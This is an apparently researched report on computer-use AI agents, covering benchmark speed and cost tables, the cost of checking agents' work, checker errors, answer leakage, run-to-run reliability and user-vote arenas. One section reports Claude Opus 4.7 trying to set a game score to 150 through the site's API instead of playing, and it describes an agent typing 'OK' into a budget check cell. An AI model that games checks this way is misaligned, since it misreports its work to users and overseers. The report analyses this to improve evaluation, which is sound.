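The researchers used a sample of each benchmark to save money. They removed the OSWorld tasks that depend on live websites, which left 295, then chose 50 on which earlier agents had a similar pattern of scores to the full 295. They chose 52 long tasks from OSWorld 2.0 in the same way. Agents rank in nearly the same order on the samples as on the larger sets, but their speeds match less closely. For agents not used to choose the tasks, average times on the 50 short tasks differed from those on all 295 by about 31 seconds.

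The table shows average partial scores, times and costs per task for some of the agents, with their reasoning settings in brackets.

| Agent | Short tasks | Time | Cost | Long tasks | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (low) | 90.8% | 90 s | $0.53 | 68.2% | 15 min | $6.34 |
| GPT-6 Astra (extra high) | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.71 | 76.9% | 21 min | $8.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 (low) | 87.6% | 86 s | $0.39 | 52.1% | 23 min | $10.01 |
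| Gemini 3.8 Flash (low) | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.11 | 35.3% | 23 min | $1.88 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (medium) | 91.6% | 250 s | $0.22 | 59.9% | 34 min | $2.91 |
| Kimi K3 (maximum) | 89.6% | 444 s | $0.50 | 28.5% | 80 min | $5.63 |

Astra took an average of 90 seconds, while the students in the original OSWorld study took a median of 112 seconds. These figures don't prove that Astra is faster than people, because the tasks differ and an average isn't directly comparable with a median. The gap is much clearer on the long tasks, which would take a skilled person an estimated median of 1.6 hours.

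The best reasoning setting depends on the task. Switching Gemini 3.8 Flash from low to medium reasoning doubled its time on short tasks without improving its score, but raised its score on long tasks by almost 25 points.

In OpenAI's latency simulations for OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75. These times are longer than the 15–21 minutes in the table, possibly because of the choice of tasks, the harness or the simulation itself. Developers can pay double for a fast mode that runs Astra at up to twice the speed.

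### Where the time goes

The model takes up most of the time in each step. Of the 90 seconds Astra takes on a short task, about 76 go to the model and the agent's own software, 13 to carrying out actions and returning screenshots, and one to pauses the agent requests.

Earlier agents were much slower. In *OSWorld-Human*, an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, a job that should take a person under 30 seconds. The two agents in its timing study spent 87% and 97% of their time planning actions and judging or reflecting on them. Later steps could take three times as long as early ones, because each request to the model included all previous steps. Even the best agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary.

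Pauses between actions also slow agents down. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, the harness waited three seconds after each action so that the screen could update. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per task when it took them one at a time, so the pauses alone took about 16 minutes per task.

However, removing the pauses can make an agent slower. The Carnegie Mellon researchers built a faster connection that cut the time for handling actions and screenshots from 13 seconds per task to a third of a second, but Astra's total time rose from 90 to 99 seconds. In one case, Astra opened the Save As window but received a screenshot taken before the window appeared. It asked for another screenshot 5.8 seconds later, a much longer delay than the time saved by the faster connection at that step.

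Repeated mistakes waste time too. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) found that a small model's failed runs were much longer than its successful ones and repeated more actions. It proposes using the small model by default and switching to a stronger one at signs of trouble. This cut costs by up to 74.6% and time by up to 45.8% compared with always using the stronger model, with similar success.

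A model that reasons too little can also get stuck. On the 50 short tasks, Gemini 3 Flash Preview averaged 492 seconds at low effort and 268 at medium effort. At low effort, it sometimes kept trying to enter spreadsheet text with key combinations instead of typing it.

Agents take longer when they check their work as they go. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes TaskVM, a system with built-in verification. It averaged 554 seconds per trial, compared with 250 for an ordinary agent. Verification accounts for only part of the difference, because TaskVM also builds and updates its own record of the task. The extra five minutes may be worthwhile when editing a payroll file but not when changing a font.

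### Several actions in one step

An agent can save time by requesting several actions before it looks at the screen again. One Calc task in OSWorld is to clean up a list of film titles. Astra completed it correctly in all five of its runs, but at very different speeds:

| | Slowest method | Fastest method |
|---|---|---|
| What Astra did | Entered separate formulas for successive rows and reopened the Paste Special window | Selected C2 to C29, entered one formula for all the rows and saved |
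| Steps | 7 | 2 |
| Time | 97 s | 40 s |

Limiting Astra to one action per step at extra-high effort left its score on the 50 tasks at 91.6% but raised its average time from 127 to 183 seconds. It took slightly fewer actions in total but needed 16.5 steps instead of 7.1, and each step required its own screenshot and request to the model.

Grouping several actions into one step doesn't always make an agent faster. It cut Kimi K3's time from 606 to 444 seconds at maximum effort, but raised the time from 305 to 358 seconds at high effort. It also doesn't necessarily save much money. With several actions per step, Claude Opus 4.8 needed 103 steps per OSWorld 2.0 task instead of 191, but its cost fell only from about $76 to $72.

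### What a completed long task costs

The average cost of a fully completed task is the cost per attempt divided by the strict completion rate. With several actions per step, Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt and completed 20.6% of the tasks, so each completed task cost about $350. GPT-5.5 cost about $26 per attempt and completed 13.0%, or about $196 per completed task.

Someone also has to check which results are good. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, experts reviewing an AI-made result took 109 minutes on average, at an average cost of $86. The last column below adds $86 for every attempt, including failures. This is only an illustration, since OSWorld 2.0 results may be quicker to check.

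| Model, June 2026 | Cost per attempt | Strict completion | Cost per completed task | With $86 of checking per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | $2.40 | 4.6% | $52 | $1,922 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $33.60 | 18.2% | $185 | $657 |
| GPT-5.5 | $25.50 | 13.0% | $196 | $858 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $72.40 | 20.6% | $351 | $769 |

Someone has to check about 22 of MiniMax M3's results to find one good one, so it is no longer cheap once the cost of checking is included. Opus 4.8 costs more per completed task than GPT-5.5 before checking is included, but less afterwards, because fewer of its results are failures.

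These figures are averages over many tasks, so a user can't count on completing a particular task by spending $350 on retries. When Astra attempted each of the 50 short tasks five times, it fully completed 42 on every attempt, two on four attempts and six on none. Allowing five attempts instead of one raised the share of tasks completed at least once only from 87.2% to 88.0%.

Costs have fallen since June. Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026) reported in August that the company's agent cost $15.70 per task and completed 28.25% of tasks, or about $56 per completed task. By October, on a newer release of the benchmark, it cost $14.34 per task and completed 41.7%, or about $34 per completed task. Simular attributes the savings partly to having the agent write code for longer stretches of work and use specialist models for jobs such as finding buttons.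 Simular sells the agent and, as Steel.dev notes, helped to create the benchmark, but it has published step-by-step records of the October runs for others to inspect.

The Carnegie Mellon results suggest a similar cost for GPT-6 Astra. It fully completed the same 13 of the 52 long tasks at all four reasoning settings, so its strict completion rate was at least 25% at each. At extra-high effort, the average cost per completed task was at most about $33.

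At $86 for 109 minutes, or about $47 an hour, a person would cost about $76 for a 1.6-hour task. Not counting the cost of checking the work, each task completed by GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 cost well over twice that, while the newer agents cost less than half of it. But agents are more likely to complete shorter tasks, which a person would also do for less than $76.

### When checking saves no time

Many comparisons between agents and people leave out the work of checking what the agents produce. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents took 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while one agent cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. People may still need to verify the agents' work, according to the paper.

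*GDPval* includes a more realistic calculation, in which an expert reviews the agent's result and then spends time fixing it if necessary. In the worst case, the person has to redo every failed task from scratch:

```
person's time = checking time + (1 − completion rate) × time to do the task
```

This saves time only if checking takes less than the completion rate multiplied by the time a person would take to do the task. For a 96-minute task, checking must take less than 20 minutes at Opus 4.8's completion rate of 20.6%, or less than 40 minutes at the 41.7% that Simular and Anthropic now report for their best systems. If checking took 109 minutes, the person would be quicker doing the task themselves, even if the agent never made a mistake.

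A person can often repair a nearly finished file instead of starting again. The time needed to check a file varies a lot. Someone can quickly see whether a report has page numbers, but might need an hour to trace the formulas in a budget.

### Office tasks weighted by time and price

Zhou and colleagues at Baidu measured the cost of office work most directly, using 100 tasks that a junior worker or assistant might do. They hired 20 people and had at least two do each task without AI. The fastest workers earned bonuses, but an expert had to accept each file first, and time spent on corrections counted. For each task, they averaged the two shortest times.

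Each task also has a price. About 20% of the prices come from people who had outsourced similar work online, and experts estimated the rest. The average task takes 2.3 hours and is worth $6.86, or about $3 an hour.

Five models from Chinese laboratories did the tasks in the same harness, using code without screen control. In addition to the ordinary score, the researchers calculated two weighted scores, one multiplying each task's score by its hours and the other by its price. Half the credit on a four-hour task therefore counts as two hours of work.

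| Worker | Score out of 100 | Work done, out of 232 hours | Value, out of $686 | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.8 | 54.5 | $145 | $6.86 | 139 min |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.9 | 30.1 | $94 | $1.48 | 31 min |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.5 | 34.7 | $107 | $0.22 | 12 min |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0 | 31.3 | $96 | $0.77 | 23 min |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.5 | 27.1 | $79 | $0.61 | 11 min |
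| MiniMax M3 | 13.8 | 30.8 | $77 | $1.76 | 137 min |

All five models were cheaper and faster than people, though MiniMax M3 was only about 2% faster, and all produced worse files. GLM-5.2 had the highest average score among the models, but Qwen3.7-Plus did more on the longer and more valuable tasks and cost about a seventh as much.

The quality comparison favours people because their score uses the best file submitted for each task. The cost and time columns cover only one worker, so getting the better of two files would cost an employer about twice as much. Even the best human files scored zero on 29% of the tasks, compared with 38% for Qwen3.7-Plus and 51% for MiniMax M3. Experts had accepted the human files that scored zero, so the automatic checks may be stricter than many employers' standards.

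The gap also depends on the type of work. Several models did best at adding annotations and extracting data, and some came close to people on Excel files. The models generally did worse on presentations and on requests to make a document look better.

Whether an agent saves money depends heavily on local wages. At $3 an hour, half an hour of checking costs about $1.50, roughly seven times what Qwen3.7-Plus costs for the whole task. GPT-5.5 cost $25.50 per attempt on OSWorld 2.0. At that price, an agent would cost almost four times as much as a person earning $3 an hour, even without checking.

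## How far can benchmark scores be trusted?

Benchmarks sometimes fail an agent for work that a person would accept. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures, and concluded that 23 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases (10.7%) the checker had rejected a correct result, and in seven (4.7%) the task was broken. Cases where a checker accepts bad work are harder to count. Even an accurate score from one run doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again.

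### Correct work marked as a failure

| Benchmark | What it tests | Failures reviewed | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Desktop programs | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Copies of websites | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | Websites with images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Records in a business system | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
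| AssistantBench | The live web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All five | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

OSWorld is the only one of the five benchmarks that includes office programs. One of its tasks involves the battery percentage of a virtual machine that has no battery. In WebArena, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations but was marked as failing because the checker compared its answer with a fixed text. WorkArena's checkers made no errors in the sample of 24 failures, but if 12% of all the failures they recorded were mistaken, a sample of that size would still contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.05).

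These rates are rough because they depend on who labelled the attempts. Two AI models labelled every attempt, and two groups of people labelled 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. On those 104, 7.7% of the verdicts were wrong by Claude's labels and 20.2% by those of one group of people.

Suppose an agent has a reported score of 60%. If the checker wrongly rejected 10.7% of the remaining 40%, and none of its passes were false, the true score would be:

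```
60% + 40% × 10.7% ≈ 64%
```

Statistical uncertainty in the 10.7% rate puts the result between about 63% and 67%. With OSWorld's own rate of 14.0%, it would be about 66%.

The error rate probably isn't the same for better agents, though. If a test has 100 tasks and the checker rejects every solution to four of them, it causes 10% of the failures of an agent that fails 40 tasks, but 40% of the failures of an agent that fails only ten. Checker errors therefore matter most for the best agents. On OSWorld, Epoch AI's estimate of the share of faulty tasks is already about as large as the best agent's failure rate.

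### False passes and exploited checkers

Dong and colleagues audited only failures, so they can't tell how many passes were false. In the WordEval comparison described earlier, people rejected 3% of the documents the checker had passed and accepted 25% of those it had failed. If those rates applied to a reported score of 60%, the true score would be about 68%. Other checkers may instead be too lenient. The AI judge in MBABench-2.0, for example, missed 11% of the faults that experts found in financial models.

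A false pass usually means the checker tests less than the instruction asks for, for example by accepting a typed total instead of a formula. Dong and colleagues recommend testing each checker on both correct and incorrect results before using it to score agents.

Agents can also try to satisfy the checker without doing what the user wants. One OSWorld 2.0 task requires the agent to play a game. In an example from Steelman Labs, Claude Opus 4.7 instead tried to set its recorded score to 150 through the website's programming interface. The company doesn't report whether the checker gave credit for this.

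Bypassing the interface can be legitimate. In another task, GPT-5.5 and Opus bought a train ticket by sending the order straight to the website's server, and the user would still get a ticket. A made-up game score would be useless to the user. The office equivalent of faking the score would be an agent that is asked to correct a budget until its check cell shows "OK" but just types "OK" into the cell.

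A checker that looks only at that cell would give the wrong verdict, but anyone who reviewed the trajectory could see what had happened. Such reviews need complete records. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one of their two AI reviewers detected 8 wrongly rejected results instead of 14, and the other detected 6 instead of 10.

### Leaked tasks and answers

Benchmark tasks are often public, so a model may have seen them in training, or its developer may have tuned it on them. An agent with web access can also look for the answers during the test. For instance, OSWorld's task file for the invoice pivot table gives the name of the reference workbook. A high score could partly reflect access to the answers instead of skill with spreadsheets.

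A company that tests agents on its own past work can have the same problem. If the test is to write September's sales report and the finished report is still in the company's document store, the agent may find it instead of writing its own. Dong and colleagues also warn against reusing records of test runs as training data.

Blocking internet access stops agents from searching for answers during the test, but tasks that need the web can't be run this way. Changing the file names, layouts and figures makes memorised answers less useful. Benchmark designers can also keep replacing old tasks, but then scores from different years are no longer comparable. Little is known about how much leakage has raised office scores, including those on OfficeEval's exam papers.

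### Would the agent succeed again?

Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on OSWorld. If an agent has an 86% chance of completing each of five documents, and the outcomes are independent, it will complete all five about 47% of the time (0.86⁵ ≈ 0.47).

Small differences between high scores matter more than they appear to. Z Potentials' *深度｜a16z对谈OpenAI产品负责人* (2026), a Chinese account of a podcast with two of OpenAI's computer-use product leads, highlights the gap between 97% and 99% reliability. An agent that is 97% reliable on each document has a 54% chance of getting all of 20 documents right, and one that is 99% reliable has an 82% chance.

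Repeating the same task is different from doing several unrelated ones. In the test described earlier, GPT-6 Astra tried 50 short tasks five times each and completed 42 of them every time. If the attempts had been independent, with the same average success rate, it would have completed only about 25 every time. A user whose monthly report resembles one of the 42 tasks it always completed can therefore expect steady results.

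A weaker model can get the same score twice even when many of its task outcomes change. *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing agents' failures, ran four models twice on the same 278 tasks. GPT-5 mini, working from screenshots, passed 52.5% both times, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different outcome in the second run. About 24 tasks went from fail to pass, and about 24 went from pass to fail.

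*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated runs on OSWorld to study randomness during a run, ambiguous instructions and changes in the agent's approach. In the text box alignment task described earlier, an agent might move the box in one run and align the text inside it in the next. The paper recommends letting agents ask about such ambiguities, and choosing methods that work consistently over those that work only sometimes.

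Benchmarks and AI developers differ in how many runs they report:

| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| PPT-Eval | Average of three |
| *ComponentBench*, repeat test | Two |
| cua-speedrun, Astra on short tasks | Five |
| OSWorld-Verified leaderboard | Mostly one |
| EditPPT | One |
| OSWorld 2.0, June results | One |
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Fable 5.1 | Average of five |
| OSWorld 2.0, Gemini 4 Argon | Best of three |

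An average of several runs is steadier than a single result, but it doesn't show whether the agent passes the same tasks each time. The best of three runs is likely to be better than the result a user would usually get. Reporting the share of tasks that an agent passes in every run, alongside the average, would be more useful.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting several measures separately, including success across runs, consistency on equivalent inputs, and the frequency and severity of errors. Testers should also set minimum acceptable results before they start. A single combined score could hide the fact that an agent formats reports perfectly but occasionally sends one to the wrong client.

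### Uneven human baselines and unchecked changes

The meaning of "better than people" varies between studies because researchers recruit different people and test them under different conditions. OSWorld used students who were new to the programs, SpreadsheetBench used Excel experts, and the Baidu study counted only the best human file for each task. OSWorld 2.0 and MBABench-2.0 have no human baseline.

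Many checkers also ignore changes outside the task. On the medium tasks in Wu and Wu's file-editing test, counting damage elsewhere in the file lowers Codex's score from 70% to 63%.

### Letting users judge

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Agent Arena*, replaced fixed checkers with votes from users. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. A comparison works like this:

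1. The user chooses Windows or Ubuntu, sets up the desktop and writes a task. Users can upload their own files.
2. Two anonymous agents attempt the task on identical virtual machines.
3. The user watches recordings of both, picks the better one or declares a tie, and marks whether each result is correct.
4. The site reveals which agents they were.

The researchers kept 2,201 votes on 12 agents from 1,058 users. They turned the votes into ratings similar to those of chess players, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one agent will beat the other:

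```
chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))
```

A tie counts as half a win. The table shows seven of the agents.

| Agent | Rating | Votes | Marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 416 | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 507 | 52.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 533 | 49.9% |
| OpenAI Operator | 1064 | 511 | 37.4% |
| CoAct-1 | 1043 | 110 | 41.8% |
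| GPT-5 | 1002 | 108 | 34.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 829 | 377 | 11.8% |

By this formula, Claude Sonnet 4 would beat CoAct-1 about 67% of the time. But on OSWorld's leaderboard, CoAct-1 scored 60.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.9%. CoAct-1 can write code as well as click, and Wang and colleagues found that it often used code on everyday tasks that needed only a few clicks. The arena also stopped agents after 50 steps, while CoAct-1 had 150 for its OSWorld score.

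The rankings differ partly because of the choice of tasks. Among 1,000 user tasks, UI-TARS-1.5 ranked higher on those that resembled OSWorld's than on those that didn't. Its developers may have tuned it for such tasks, or it may just be better at them.

Correctness had the strongest influence on votes. When both agents succeeded, users showed no consistent preference for the faster one or the one that took fewer steps. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. Some users preferred an agent that failed but had understood the request and tried to correct its mistakes. That preference is reasonable, but it makes the ratings a poor measure of how many files are ready to send.

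The arena has several weaknesses:

- **Few votes for some agents.** CoAct-1 and GPT-5 each had about a quarter as many votes as Claude Sonnet 4.
- **Many ties.** About a third of all votes were ties, including those in which both agents did badly.
- **The step limit.** When the researchers cut 100 comparisons to 15 steps and collected new votes, the new ranking correlated only 0.71 with the original. The 50-step limit may likewise put agents that do well on long tasks at a disadvantage.
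- **Excluded tasks.** The researchers removed tasks that needed accounts, payments or system-level changes.
- **Old models.** The agents date from 2024 and 2025.

Office work is also only part of the test. LibreOffice made up about 14% of the desktop setups that users chose, and the Chrome browser about 46%.

Documents pose a further problem because users judge the agents from screen recordings, in which a typed total looks the same as a calculated one. A good test of a quarterly report would need both a file checker, which could detect the difference, and a user, who could better judge whether an open-ended request had a sensible result.

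### Is computer use solved?

Furze (2026) argued in September, in *Computer Using AI is Solved*, that computer use has, "for the most part, been solved". The evidence is mainly personal experience. Furze, a consultant and author, uses Claude in a browser to manage parts of a website, update course materials and do business administration. Furze also cites the release of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

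The agent has certainly improved a lot since its first version. *Claude Computer Use* (Furze, 2024) describes a test in which Claude took about 2 minutes and 40 seconds to open a mock course website, find an assignment and write a "terrible" response. But the 2026 judgement isn't based on a count of successes and failures. Regular users also learn which jobs an agent handles well, and may stop giving it the others.

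Steelman Labs argued the opposite in July. It relied on low scores on long tasks and on examples of agents avoiding the interface. It also cited WebGames, a set of simple browser tasks that need the reactions and motor control of an ordinary user. People pass more than 95% of them, and the company says that models are far behind. Its main figures are now out of date:

| Test | Best score cited in July | Later scores |
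|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, strict completion | 20.6% | 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, on revised tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam | 26.2% | 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra; 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra on version 1.1 |

The Agents' Last Exam scores come from different testers and versions, so they show the direction of change better than its size. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, but this is a partial score and can't be compared with the 20.6%.

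The company's explanation for the low scores has also weakened. It argued that the main bottleneck might be agents' inability to use an interface as people do, and that larger models wouldn't fix this. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right place to click in detailed professional software, OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test uses still images, though, so the result doesn't show that Astra can react to a moving screen.

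Dong and colleagues provide further evidence that inaccurate clicking isn't the main bottleneck. Of the 122 failures that were actually the agent's fault, they attributed 13.9% to errors in carrying out actions, such as clicking in the wrong place. Planning errors accounted for 35.2%, and failure to check or respond to results for 39.3%. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results", which more accurate clicking wouldn't have fixed.

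Steelman Labs is still right that agents are unreliable on long tasks, even with a score of 41.7%. According to Z Potentials, the OpenAI product leads in the podcast say that agents can now do anything a person can do with a computer. That is a stronger claim than Furze's, and it is hard to reconcile with the OSWorld 2.0 results. Both Steelman Labs and the product leads have a commercial interest in how reliable agents are thought to be.

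The number of people who use agents also can't confirm or refute benchmark scores. Fortune (2026) reported in September that computer-use agents were still not a mainstream part of most people's work, but people may avoid a capable tool because of its price, their employer's rules or habit.

Furze and Steelman Labs are partly judging different tasks. Furze describes tasks chosen by an experienced user, while OSWorld 2.0 uses long tasks that the agent has to finish without anyone correcting it. A log of 100 of Furze's ordinary tasks, each repeated several times and checked afterwards, would be better evidence than either article offers.
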